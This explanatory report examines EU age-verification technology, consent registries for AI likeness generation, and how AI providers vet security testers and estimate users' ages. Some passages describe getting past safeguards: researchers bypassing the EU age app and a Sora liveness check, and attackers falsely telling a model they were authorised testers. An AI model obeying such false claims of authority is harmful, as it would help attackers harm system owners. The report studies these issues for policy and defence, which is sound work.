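| One site | That he is over 18 and who issued the proof, which usually gives away his country | That he is over 18, with less of a clue to his country |
| Two sites comparing records | Nothing more, unless his phone reuses a statement | Nothing more |
| The issuer and a site together | His identity, if the issuer secretly kept copies of the signatures | Nothing more |

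When the European design uses zero-knowledge proofs, an issuer can't track the use of a credential, because the site sends the issuer nothing and the issuer couldn't match the proof to its records even if the site did. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objects that an issuer could track every use, which is a stronger objection to the plain signed statements. With a site's help, an issuer that broke the rules, or that a government compelled to break them, could identify the man from those statements. The European Commission has called the app "completely anonymous", as Tech Policy Press reports, which is too strong a claim for phones that send signed statements.

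*Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi, points out that the blueprint lets the same organisation issue the proofs and supply the app. The app has to show the user which site is asking, so even with better proofs, the user has to trust that it doesn't also report the site to the app's maker. Publishing the source code helps, but most people install a finished app and can't tell whether it matches the published code.

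A site can also recognise visitors by means other than the proof, such as a cookie or an internet address. The AI provider in the example already has the man's name, email address and payment details. An anonymous proof of age would keep his passport out of the provider's files, where a breach like Discord's could expose it, but it wouldn't make him anonymous to the provider.

Because this design stops issuers from seeing where their proofs go, they can't easily charge for each check. The industry's association, AVPA, therefore expects any fees to be charged when an issuer provides a credential or a product is certified. That would suit small sites, which would no longer pay for every visitor.

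### The European app and wallet in late 2026

Ordinary users of the European app have had to wait for zero-knowledge proofs, the stronger kind of proof. The European Commission planned to add them before the end of 2025. When the Commission declared the app ready in April 2026, Biometric Update found that the proofs could be activated on Android but were still pending for iPhones. EFF later wrote that they worked only in a closed demonstration version. The August revision of the Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* made them mandatory, with signed statements as a fallback for phones that can't produce them.

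Each country has to build its own app from the blueprint, so a new blueprint doesn't immediately change what is on anyone's phone. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are running pilots, and the November update of the *EU Age Verification Blueprint* added instructions for sites that want to test with the Danish and French versions. The European Commission (2026) has urged all member states to make an app available by the end of the year. But as PPC Land (2026) stresses, this is a recommendation rather than a regulation, so countries aren't obliged to comply.

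The app is a small forerunner of the EU's digital identity wallet, which will hold identity cards, driving licences and education records. Member states had to offer the wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. By December, a Latvian official was saying practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

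The timetable matters directly to AI companies because a proposed EU law would extend age checks to AI services as well as social media, games and app stores (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). The wallet would be the long-term way to prove age.

The app has also had security problems. Within hours of its presentation in April, the security researcher Paul Moore showed he could bypass it in under two minutes. He also found sensitive data unprotected on the phone, as heise online's *EU age verification app* reports. In July he bypassed a revised version, according to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*.

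Approov, a company that sells protection for apps, divides Moore's results into two groups. In the first, the system accepted software that wasn't the genuine app. Approov considers this solvable, and the August revision addresses it by requiring issuers to check that an app is genuine before giving it proofs. In the second, the app, the phone and the adult's credential were all real, but someone other than that adult was using the browser. Approov says that no product of this type, including its own, can prevent this. The claim is credible because the company would gain from saying the opposite.

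Moore goes further, telling TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem* that "the concept simply doesn't work, even if the implementation were perfect." Another expert in the same article thinks a well-built system could be a major breakthrough, because people could prove their age without giving a site their whole identity. The two are judging the app by different standards. It can protect an honest adult's privacy very well and still let a teenager in with somebody else's proof.

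### Lent and sold proofs

Suppose one adult's credential is used for 500 age checks in a day. If each check revealed his driving licence number, sites that compared their records would find the same number 500 times and know something was wrong. With unlinkable proofs, the sites can't distinguish these checks from checks on 500 different adults. Unlinkability prevents sites from tracking honest users, but it also prevents them from noticing that a credential has been lent or sold. Any remedy has to give up some privacy or convenience, or exclude some people.

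One remedy is to bind the credential to a phone by keeping its key in a secure chip that never releases it, so a copy on another phone is useless. The European Commission requires this for phones that have such a chip. It decided not to exclude older phones without one, so their credentials are easier to copy. Even with a chip, people can share a credential by lending their phone, because the chip ties the credential to the phone and not to a person.

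The app can also require a PIN, a fingerprint or a face before each proof. This stops a child who picks up a parent's unlocked phone, unless the child knows the PIN. It doesn't help if an adult has enrolled on the child's own phone, because the app then accepts the child's fingerprint. To prevent that, the app would have to compare the user's face with the enrolled adult's at every use. The European Commission rejected this as a disproportionate invasion of privacy for a yes-or-no question.

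A third possibility is to check that the phone and the browser are close together, as the app's default method does. This should stop strangers from answering checks from far away, but only on sites that use that method. It can't stop a willing adult from passing a check for a child in the same room. The European Commission accepts that this will always be possible and aims instead to prevent lending from growing into a business.

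Limits on use serve that aim. Each signed statement works once, and issuers should restrict how many batches a person can obtain. An adult allowed one batch every three months could pass at most 30 checks for other people in that time. But to enforce the limit, the issuer has to keep a record of who has received what, whereas the most private issuer would keep no records. Short expiry dates also reduce privacy, because an honest user must enrol again at least four times a year, and the system handles passports and faces during enrolment.

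The limits may also be weakest with zero-knowledge proofs, which offer the most privacy. The European Commission applies single use to the signed statements, which a site could recognise if it received them again. A zero-knowledge proof contains nothing the site could recognise, so the site couldn't tell how many times a phone had used the same credential. The app could keep count, but then the limit would work only if nobody tampered with the app.

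Cryptographers can build a counter into the proof instead. For example, the phone could add a code calculated from the site's name, the date and a secret in the credential. A second proof for the same site on the same day would produce the same code, and the site could refuse it without learning whose it was. But the site would also recognise honest visitors who came back that day, and someone lending out their credential could still do so for many different sites.

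Unlinkable proofs would also make it harder for an AI provider to ban users who falsely declare consent. If the man was banned for lying about the woman's consent but could open a second account with a fresh, unlinkable proof that he was an adult, the ban would achieve little unless his payment details identified him.

The European design also does not require a way to cancel an individual proof. If thieves stole an issuer's secret key, forged proofs could circulate for up to three months. The European Commission accepts this risk because the proof concerns a "comparatively low-stakes yes/no statement", and it advises adding a way to cancel proofs when the stakes are higher. A credential recording that a woman agrees to be copied would need one, since she may change her mind.

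### The critics and the regulators

More than 400 security researchers have signed an open letter arguing that age checks would do more harm than good even if their designers took care over privacy. EFF, which cites the letter, fears that credential issuers could become a single point of failure for access to the internet. Hackers could attack them, and a government could pressure them to cut somebody off. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, researchers at the browser company Brave, also warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that credentials from central authorities risk excluding people and create new points of control.

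These objections hold even if the mathematics is sound. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything about a credential except whether the user has one, and people without a suitable phone or an accepted document don't have one. For this reason, EFF asked in its earlier criticism of the app who would be left out. The app also offers enrolment over the counter and through banks, which should help some of these people. Sites would help more by accepting several kinds of proof, but the alternatives usually reveal more about the user, so people with the fewest documents may have to give up the most privacy.

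The regulators' replies deal mainly with security and data protection. The European Commission (2026) wants independent scrutiny of each country's app and will publish a list of providers that meet its standards. The Latvian official says the wallet will be optional. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom concedes that no method eliminates circumvention and argues for several layers of protection, including in app stores, operating systems and devices. It also reminds services of their duties under data-protection law.

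Independent testing is a good response to the flaws Moore found in April, and it might have caught them before the launch. It doesn't resolve the worry about control, because a well-tested issuer can still refuse somebody a credential. The word "optional" also means less if more sites require proof and the other ways of giving it are worse. Adding layers could make evasion harder, but each one adds another company that learns something about the user's age.

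Approov predicts that every public failure of the private approach will become an argument for a more invasive one, until proving your age means proving your identity. So far the Commission has resisted, refusing to require face scans at every use even after Moore got past the app a second time. But it based that refusal on the low stakes of a single age check. A copied face or voice can do its owner far more harm, so the same reasoning might well justify asking owners to appear on camera before anyone uses their face or voice.

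## Can consent be recorded so that a generator can look it up?

The European age app lets a phone prove a fact with a signed statement, and a depicted person could similarly sign a statement of consent. A generator would look for that statement before making a video of her and refuse if it found none. Most of the same cryptography would work. But age is about the easiest personal fact a website could ask for, and signatures don't solve the problems that make consent harder.

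### Why consent is harder to prove than age

An age check involves only the user, who wants the service and so has a reason to cooperate. A consent check would also involve the woman in the dinner photograph, who wants nothing from the provider. An honest brother would have to get her to complete a check on a service she may never have heard of. Some adults left pornography sites rather than complete an age check, so a check that takes two people will probably put off more of the honest users.

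Someone who is over 18 today will be over 18 for life, so the European age app loses little by having no way to cancel individual proofs. Consent can be withdrawn, so a generator must check that it still applies. If it checks a registry before every video, whoever runs the registry learns who is making videos of whom. The age app never tells the issuer where a proof goes, and a consent scheme can match that privacy only by accepting some delay. For example, the depicted person's phone could issue statements that expire after a day, but then a withdrawal might take a day to work.

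A passport office can confirm someone's age because governments record births, but no office records whether a woman agreed to a birthday video. Only she can say whether she agreed, and an outside body can confirm at most that the signature is hers. Borrowed credentials are a problem here, as they are for the age app, because a husband who knows her PIN could sign for her.

Whether someone is over 18 is also the same yes-or-no question on every site, whereas consent covers some uses and not others. If the sister allowed "a birthday greeting", the generator still has to decide whether that includes one in which she makes fun of her boss. Experience with age checks doesn't help with this decision, because a birth date doesn't need to be interpreted.

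A consent record would protect the woman only from generators that look it up. The laws had a similar limit in the American data, where half of the time spent on adult sites was on sites that the laws never reached in practice.

### What a check at each request would fix

Pistilli and Trevelin sort the difficulties with consent to AI into a scope problem, a temporality problem and an autonomy trap. They focus mostly on people whose data is used to train a model. A check at each request happens later, when the model runs, and helps with some of these difficulties much more than with others.

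The scope problem is that people can't foresee what they are agreeing to. A voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks may find that the same model can make her endorse a politician or give financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. That seems too strong if a system compares each script with what she allowed, because she then doesn't have to foresee every output. She could also approve every script herself, but a popular actor might get thousands of requests a day, and their chapter describes "consent fatigue", in which people who face constant requests start approving them too easily. She would probably write general rules and trust software to apply them.

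The temporality problem is that consent to AI has no natural end and people can't really take it back. Once a model has learned from someone's recordings, it is hard to remove their influence, and "machine unlearning" methods still work poorly at scale. Checking consent at each request reduces this problem. The model may still be able to imitate the actor, but the provider can refuse to run it for that purpose as soon as she withdraws consent. The provider can't recall videos that users have already downloaded, and some of them may end up in the training data for the next model.

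The autonomy trap is that consenting today can narrow a person's choices later, for instance because synthetic versions of her shape how other people see her. Checking requests one at a time does little to prevent this. Each audiobook might fall within the actor's permission, but together they might still replace the work she relied on for income. An expiry date on her consent or a cap on the number of outputs would at least give her a chance to reconsider.

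### A registry that refuses by default

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI propose this kind of check in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026). They build it around a consent registry, a database of who permits which uses of their likeness or work.

A program called the User Intent Agent reads the request and picks out anything unique it refers to, such as a named singer or song. It passes these references to an Opt-in Agent, which determines whether anyone holds rights in them and queries the registry. The registry returns each rights holder's conditions, and the Opt-in Agent compares them with the request. If the request meets all of them, the generator runs, and the system logs the event so that the rights holder can be credited and paid. Otherwise, the User Intent Agent tells the user and suggests a version that would meet the conditions.

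Absence from the registry counts as refusal. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which AI developers use whatever they find online unless the owner objects. Rights holders can change, withdraw, or set time limits on their conditions, and they can get reports of queries about them. Those reports would help the woman at the dinner table, but she would have to be in the registry to get them.

Hutiri and colleagues divide a request into parts so that people can set detailed conditions. A descriptor is the main thing the user wants to work from, a transformation changes it, and a qualifier covers matters such as quality, audience and purpose. Descriptors and transformations can be generic ("anime") or specific (a named artist). A descriptor can also be original, meaning the user supplies their own new material.

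The worked example is the prompt "Create a song from 'Rolling in the Deep' with Grimes's Voice". Grimes is a musician, and her conditions come from her pilot partnership with two companies, CreateSafe and TuneCore. The User Intent Agent extracts the song as a specific descriptor and the voice as a specific transformation. Grimes's registry entry lets users take her voice as a descriptor and combine it with original material, but it grants no permission for transformations, and this request would use her voice to transform somebody else's song. The Opt-in Agent therefore refuses the request. It would have refused anyway, because the song isn't in the registry. A user who uploaded their own recording and lyrics could have used Grimes's voice.

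Putting Grimes's voice on the user's own recording also changes that recording, yet the design treats it as a permitted combination. Software would have to distinguish permitted combinations from other changes consistently, even for prompts much vaguer than this one.

Hutiri and colleagues write that the extent to which accurate verification is possible "has not been established". Suppose the software does each of three steps correctly 95% of the time: finding the references, finding the right entries, and comparing the conditions. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in only 86% of requests, since 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. The errors also have different effects. When the registry has no entry for a singer, the system refuses the request, but when the User Intent Agent fails to detect that a prompt refers to her, the system has nothing to look up and the generator runs.

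The gap is larger for photographs. The design counts a user's own photo or song as original material and treats consent to use it as implicit. That makes sense for a singer who uploads her own recording, but it would also let the man animate the dinner photograph without any query, because he supplied the picture and named nobody in his prompt.

### A consent record and two requests

A registry for likenesses would need records that software can check. The table shows two invented examples, one for a well-known actor and one for the sister.

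| Field | The actor | The sister |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Name, profession and official website | Name, and some way to recognise her in a picture |
| Permitted requester | Any customer of one greeting-card app | Her brother's account |
| Permitted use | Spoken birthday greetings of up to 20 seconds, without endorsements | One video of her singing happy birthday, for the family |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 | In seven days |
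| Means of withdrawal | His agency changes the entry, which the generator reads before every video | She changes the entry from her phone |
| Signature | Made with the agency's key | Made with a key on her phone |

A customer of the greeting-card app types the actor's name and asks for a greeting in which he wishes her mother a happy seventieth birthday. The generator finds his entry by name, so it never needs to recognise a face. It uses his profession and website to distinguish him from anyone else with the same name. It checks the agency's signature, the expiry date and whether the agency has withdrawn the permission. Then it confirms that the request comes through the right app and compares the script with the permitted use. The generator allows the greeting, but if the customer adds a line in which the actor recommends a candidate for mayor, it refuses.

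The man's request contains only a photograph and the prompt "make her turn to the camera and sing happy birthday". The registry may hold a signed, valid record for his sister, but the generator has no name to look it up by. To find the record from the photograph, the generator must turn her face into a vector, as a voice match does with a recording, and compare it with the vector of every person in the registry. The registry therefore has to store every registered person's face in searchable form, which makes it a biometric database. The generator also has to scan the faces of people who never registered, because only a search can show whether someone is in the registry.

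Searching many faces also produces more errors than comparing two. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and a user uploads a photo of someone who isn't in the registry.

| Faces in the registry | Wrong matches to expect per photo | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

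So the same software is nearly perfect at comparing two faces and good enough for a list of ten thousand celebrities, but useless on its own for a whole country. A stricter threshold would miss more registered people. A wrong match can do harm in either direction. For example, if the colleague resembles a stranger who permits everything, the generator makes the video based on the stranger's consent.

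The generator could instead ask the man to name the person in the picture. If he types his sister's name, it fetches her record and compares the face stored there with the one in the picture. If he instead types the name of somebody who permits everything, the faces won't match. The generator no longer has to search the registry for a matching face, but the registry still has to hold a copy of each person's face.

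A live check can confirm consent without a stored record of the person's face. The provider sends the sister a link through her brother. She opens it, sees the photograph and the prompt, and approves the video in front of her phone's camera. The software runs a liveness check and compares her face with the one in the photograph. The provider then deletes both face vectors and never needs to know her name. Speechify now requires a similar match for voices, but the photograph check handles scope better because she agrees to a particular video, not to being copied in general.

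The live check has the same weaknesses as every other liveness check, including the one on Sora that Reality Defender got past. It also takes the sister a minute or two each time, which seems reasonable for a family video. A colleague who has never heard of the plan won't open the camera for him, so he would have to fake her face convincingly, which is much more work than ticking a box.

Refusing every request that shows an unregistered person would block far more users who have consent. At first, while few people were registered, it would work almost like a ban. In the earlier example, 1,000,000 users want to animate a photograph of someone they know, and 950,000 of them have that person's consent. If 1% of the people in those 950,000 pictures had registered a permission, the generator would accept 9,500 of these requests and refuse the other 940,500.

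### Registries that people can join now

RSL Media, a non-profit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, opened its Human Consent Registry on 23 June 2026 and has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation. According to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), people verify their identity and choose whether AI use of their name, image, voice and movement is permitted, conditional or not permitted. Registration is free, and people can route requests through their agent if they have one. The headline of Euronews' *Javier Bardem and Cate Blanchett launch anti-AI website* (2026) is slightly misleading, since people can also use the registry to give permission.

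The yellow light is the hardest for a generator to apply because it can mean that the user must pay, give credit or ask permission. An agent may take days to answer a request for permission, while the user expects a video within a minute. Unless the terms are simple enough for software to apply, a cautious provider would have to treat yellow as red.

The registry also works best for people who are named. According to Gizmodo, its form asks for a name, a profession, and a website or social media account, which is enough to find the actor but not the woman in an unlabelled photograph. The foundation's standard extends the RSL Standard, which attaches terms to a web address so that a publisher can, for example, demand payment each time software crawls its site. A crawler can look up those terms because it has the address, but a generator given only a face has no name to look up. *A New Framework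 for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, quotes the foundation's aim of covering the identity itself "wherever it appears". That is the right aim for likenesses, but listing a name in a database doesn't achieve it for pictures.

The main doubt so far is whether generators will check the registry at all. RSL Media's statement said that AI systems "will be able to" do so. The Human Consent Foundation's home page, *Protect Human Creativity*, names actors, film-makers, a large talent agency and a musicians' coalition as supporters, but no AI developer. TNW (2026) pointed out at the launch that the registry can't compel anyone to honour it, and Venable adds that companies acting in bad faith can decline to query it. Venable still expects responsible companies to take part to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may lead them to do so for film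 stars, whose complaints make the news, but the colleague doesn't have that leverage.

The registry could be useful as evidence even if generators ignore it. In *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*, Newman (2026) reports that the registry would generate timestamped records of consent and of later uses. A person who registered "prohibited" in July could show that a company which copied her in August could have known she had refused. Such entries matter mainly because silence still counts as permission in practice. Under the rule Hutiri and colleagues propose, nobody would need to register a refusal.

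Other organisations have their own schemes. Authentic Interactions (2026) announced an open standard called the Digital Likeness Directive a month after the registry opened. Rarimo's *Digital likeness registry*, a vendor's proposal, would spread the database over many computers and process faces on the user's device, using zero-knowledge proofs. That could reduce the data a central operator holds, but a generator with only a photograph would still need a way to find the right entry. With several registries, someone might prohibit all use in one and forget an old permission in another. A generator would then need a rule for conflicts, and following the strictest entry seems safest.

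### Searching for faces after upload

YouTube already checks videos against many people's faces, but it does so when a video is uploaded, not when someone asks a generator to make one. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a person enrols with a government-issued photo ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube derives a mathematical template of the face. YouTube scans each new upload once against the templates of everyone enrolled. If a video seems to show an altered or synthetic version of an enrolled person, YouTube queues it for that person to review, and they can request its removal. YouTube doesn't grant every request, because it makes allowances for parody and satire.

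YouTube's likeness detection system began as a pilot in 2025 and has covered creators aged 18 and over since May 2026, though not in every country. YouTube added voice matching in September to improve accuracy, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. On 4 December it began offering artists a tool that detects imitations of their singing voices, as Diab (2026) announced for the company in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. TikTok was testing its own likeness detection tool in July, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*.

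YouTube considers consent only after it has found a match. Since August, an enrolled person's claim can block a video completely, and the uploader can then dispute it. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds for a dispute: the person gave explicit consent; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it involves no AI or alteration; or the person doesn't appear in it. The uploader has to prove consent with documented permission, rather than YouTube looking it up. This burden is sensible because an honest uploader can keep a release form.

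A generator could borrow this design and scan each uploaded photograph for people who have enrolled and said no. YouTube's experience suggests that this is feasible on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because YouTube's announcement didn't disclose what proportion of disputes succeed, and because wrong matches matter less when a person reviews them than when they trigger an automatic refusal. The scan also wouldn't protect people who hadn't enrolled. The woman at the dinner table would have to give a company her passport and a video of her face to stop strangers from using her face.

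It is fair to worry about what happens to that data. YouTube keeps the template, the verification video and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, or until they turn the feature off. Rijo reports that it doesn't store data about people who appear in scanned videos but haven't enrolled. In December 2025, Biometric Update reported experts' concern that Google's privacy policy could allow it to train AI models on creators' biometric data. YouTube replied that it had never used likeness detection data that way. It now has a separate, optional checkbox for people who agree to let it use their face and voice to improve its detection models.

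### Pressure, group photos, the dead and lookalikes

A signed record can't show that the person signed freely. Pistilli and Trevelin call formal agreement by people with no real power to refuse "manufactured consent". Venable warns that companies which control distribution could make broad AI permissions a condition of work. A registry might make this worse, because one "allowed" entry would cover every generator that checks it. If a performer later withdraws permission, the studio finds out as soon as a generator refuses its next request. Short expiry dates would help a little, because letting a permission lapse is easier to explain to an employer than cancelling it.

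The dinner photograph probably shows other people too, and the sister can't consent for them. YouTube makes each person who appears on camera enrol separately. If six people are at the table and each has an 80% chance of agreeing and completing a check in time, the brother gets all six approvals only 26% of the time. A generator could avoid most of this problem by animating only the person who has approved and blurring everyone else. Songs have the same problem but no such easy remedy. A single track can have singers, a songwriter and a producer with rights in it, and Hutiri and colleagues leave open how to resolve conflicts among them.

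A dead person can't take part in a live check, and a rule against depicting anyone missing from the registry would block a video of a user's late grandmother, which is among the more harmless uses of these tools. Rights in creative work can pass to others after death, so a registry could accept an executor's signature. But someone would have to inspect a will or a court document, and the heirs may disagree. An entry could also state what the person wanted after their death, but few people's late grandmothers will have made one.

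Resemblance causes problems even without a search. An identical twin could approve a video of her sister in a live check, and a professional double might be able to do the same for an actor. A generator might also refuse to animate a woman's own holiday photo because she looks like a film star who has prohibited it. The woman could use a live check to show that the photo is of her, but a double could pass the same check with a photo of the star. The software can't tell these two cases apart, so some of them would need a human reviewer, much as YouTube has a ground of dispute for people who don't appear in a video.

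Hutiri and colleagues also leave open who should own and operate a registry, and how it would work across countries with different laws. A platform such as YouTube has the engineers and users to run one, but its business gains from more video. A non-profit would have less of a conflict of interest, though so far it has no power to make generators consult it. A government could compel them to, but it would then hold a searchable file of its citizens' faces. Any operator that answered queries would also build up a log of who had asked for videos of whom. That log would help victims trace abusers, but it would also expose a great deal about ordinary users.

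A live check on a single photograph leaves no such file, because the provider can delete the face data once the sister has approved. This makes it the better choice for private people, while a registry suits people whose names appear in prompts. Providers can start offering the live check without waiting for a national database.

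## Can providers check a user's authority, occupation or age?

A live check works because only the depicted person can pass it. A website's owner can prove ownership in a similar way, and AI providers could use that proof because their rules on security testing also require consent.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to find or exploit vulnerabilities in a system "without authorization of the system owner". It allows the same work if the user owns or runs the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is taking part in a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws. When Anthropic announced its rules on hacking in August 2025, it said it still supported finding vulnerabilities "with the system owner's consent". OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also covers testers who exceed the permission they received.

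Suppose a tester asks a model to look for weaknesses in an online shop's checkout page. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems like this so they can fix flaws before criminals find them. Like the woman in the dinner photograph, the shop's owner isn't part of the conversation, and the request reads the same whether or not she agreed to the test. Her consent can also cover one server and not another, and it can expire. But her shop has a public address that she controls, and anyone can look up what she puts there.

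### A code in the right place

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers an AI agent that carries out penetration tests, but only against domains that the customer has verified. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the tester enters a domain and AWS generates a token, a unique string of characters. Someone then has to add the token to the domain's DNS records, the public records that tell browsers where to find a site, or put it in a file on the site's web server. AWS allows testing if it finds the token there.

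*Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Huque, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) is an IETF draft of a common standard for the first method. According to the draft, the authorities that issue websites' security certificates also ask applicants to prove control of a domain.

The token proves control because nobody could have put it there before AWS generated it. If it contains 128 random bits, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A token either matches or doesn't, so it needs no threshold, unlike a voice match.

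The errors come from treating control of a domain as permission to attack it. *Domain Verification*, by Aikido, which sells penetration tests, says the check confirms that customers own the domain and "are authorized to pentest the application". Passing the check doesn't prove that authorisation. A marketing assistant who manages the shop's website may be able to add a DNS record without having the right to approve an attack on its payment system. An intruder who has taken over the web server could also add the file, although AWS says that only owners and authorised administrators can.

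Once a customer has verified example.com with a public token, AWS also allows tests of its subdomains, such as billing.example.com. The customer controls that name, but the machines it points to may belong to a billing company that hasn't agreed to the tests.

The check can also block an honest tester, since an outside consultant usually can't edit a client's DNS records. The client can add the token for her, which makes the evidence stronger because the owner's staff have taken part. If that isn't possible, she can ask AWS for manual verification and explain why she has authority to run the test, but AWS then has to judge her explanation.

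AWS can enforce all this because its own agent carries out the attack and so must be given the target. A chatbot often isn't told the target, since the tester can paste in part of the checkout page's code without naming the shop. A program written to test one site may also work against another. Providers of general-purpose models therefore mostly check the tester rather than the target.

### Approving the tester

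OpenAI and Anthropic block much advanced security work for ordinary users and allow more of it for users they have approved. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; for organisations, registration details too | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
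| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also a record of security work, such as an accreditation or staff certificates | Penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
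| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity, intended work and, for individuals, a hardware security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its abilities and its intended work | Models trained for security work, including exploits |

The tier makes an enormous difference to what a user can get. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The general model completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while the specialised model available to Red users completed 95.0%. (These figures show how much each tier unlocks, not how often OpenAI refuses people with a legitimate need.)

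One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. The request doesn't specify whose Mac it is or whether the owner has agreed. The Red model complied anyway, so approval of the user's organisation took the place of the owner's consent.

The programmes ask about the owner's consent, but they mostly accept the applicant's word. Anthropic wants in-house testing teams at companies and governments to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's "legal attestations" also come from the applicant, so they are self-attestations in the sense used here. For organisations, OpenAI makes the answers on the application form part of the contract. A false answer is therefore a breach by a company whose name OpenAI knows, which should deter more people than a box ticked from a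 throwaway email address.

A testing firm that has qualified for a tier still needs Anthropic's approval for each service it sells to clients. Under the managed-service option, clients can't prompt the model or see its raw output, so access stays with the staff of the firm that Anthropic vetted. This restriction doesn't show whether the client owns the system the firm is attacking.

### Monitoring and mistakes after approval

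Anthropic continues to check participants after approving them. It normally requires them to let it retain their data, so that it can look for misuse and have people review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers rent models, doesn't yet support that review, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent".

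Monitoring can catch an approved user who starts drafting a ransom note. It is much less useful for distinguishing an authorised test from an intrusion, because the technical steps can be identical. It also creates a privacy risk, since a record of a penetration test lists the client's weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

Approved accounts are worth stealing, so both companies have tightened their login rules. Individual applicants to OpenAI's programme go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also register a physical security key that holds a login secret nobody can copy. As with the secure chip in the European age app, the owner can still lend the key to someone else.

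These checks can delay honest users or reject their applications. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions beyond that target. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also had to correct a fault in its verification process, and some individual Blue users lost access as a result. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

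Even approved users have some requests refused. In a September email about its programme, Anthropic (2026) invited them to report suspected false positives through a form, but said ransomware development would stay blocked whatever their status. Neither company's programme pages give the number of approved users, the false rejection rate (the share of qualified applicants it rejects), or the number of approved users it later caught misusing the tools. Without the last figure, it is hard to say how well the vetting works.

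Anthropic's usage policy names a Life Sciences Verification Program with its own eligibility criteria, and approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. A provider can probably confirm that a researcher works at a real laboratory, much as it confirms a testing firm's accreditation. But a virus has no owner who could authorise an experiment by placing a token, so the provider would have to rely even more on the researcher's identity.

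### What a stated purpose is worth

Asking users why they want help is not a reliable way to check their authority, because anyone can type a false claim of permission. Attackers have already told a model, falsely, that they were legitimate security testers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people ask for help with a penetration test and 50 of them are attackers. If 80% of the honest testers and 40% of the attackers say they have permission, 760 honest testers and 20 attackers make the claim. Attackers are 2.6% of this group, compared with 5% of everyone who asked, so the claim is weak evidence of honesty. Once attackers notice that the claim works, more of them will make it. If 80% of them do, they make up 40 of the 800 people claiming permission, or 5%, and the claim is no longer evidence of honesty.

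Providers may not be able to tell who a user is from the content of their requests either. When OpenAI banned a group of accounts involved in Korean-language malware development, it found that many of their requests, such as those about debugging or browser extensions, could have come from ordinary programmers.

An admission of bad intent is still worth acting on, as when reporters told Grok that they lacked consent. A stated purpose is also more useful once the provider has checked who the user is. If a company approved to test its own servers asks about a hospital's, the provider can investigate that specific mismatch.

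### Estimating age from behaviour

AI companies have begun to ask for evidence of age and identity beyond their security programmes. OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July 2026 to let it ask consumer-plan users to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances.

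OpenAI estimates most ChatGPT users' ages without asking for a document or a photograph. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals: the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old the account is. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it can overrule the birth date they gave at sign-up. The account then moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who give their age as 13 to 17 are also placed there automatically.

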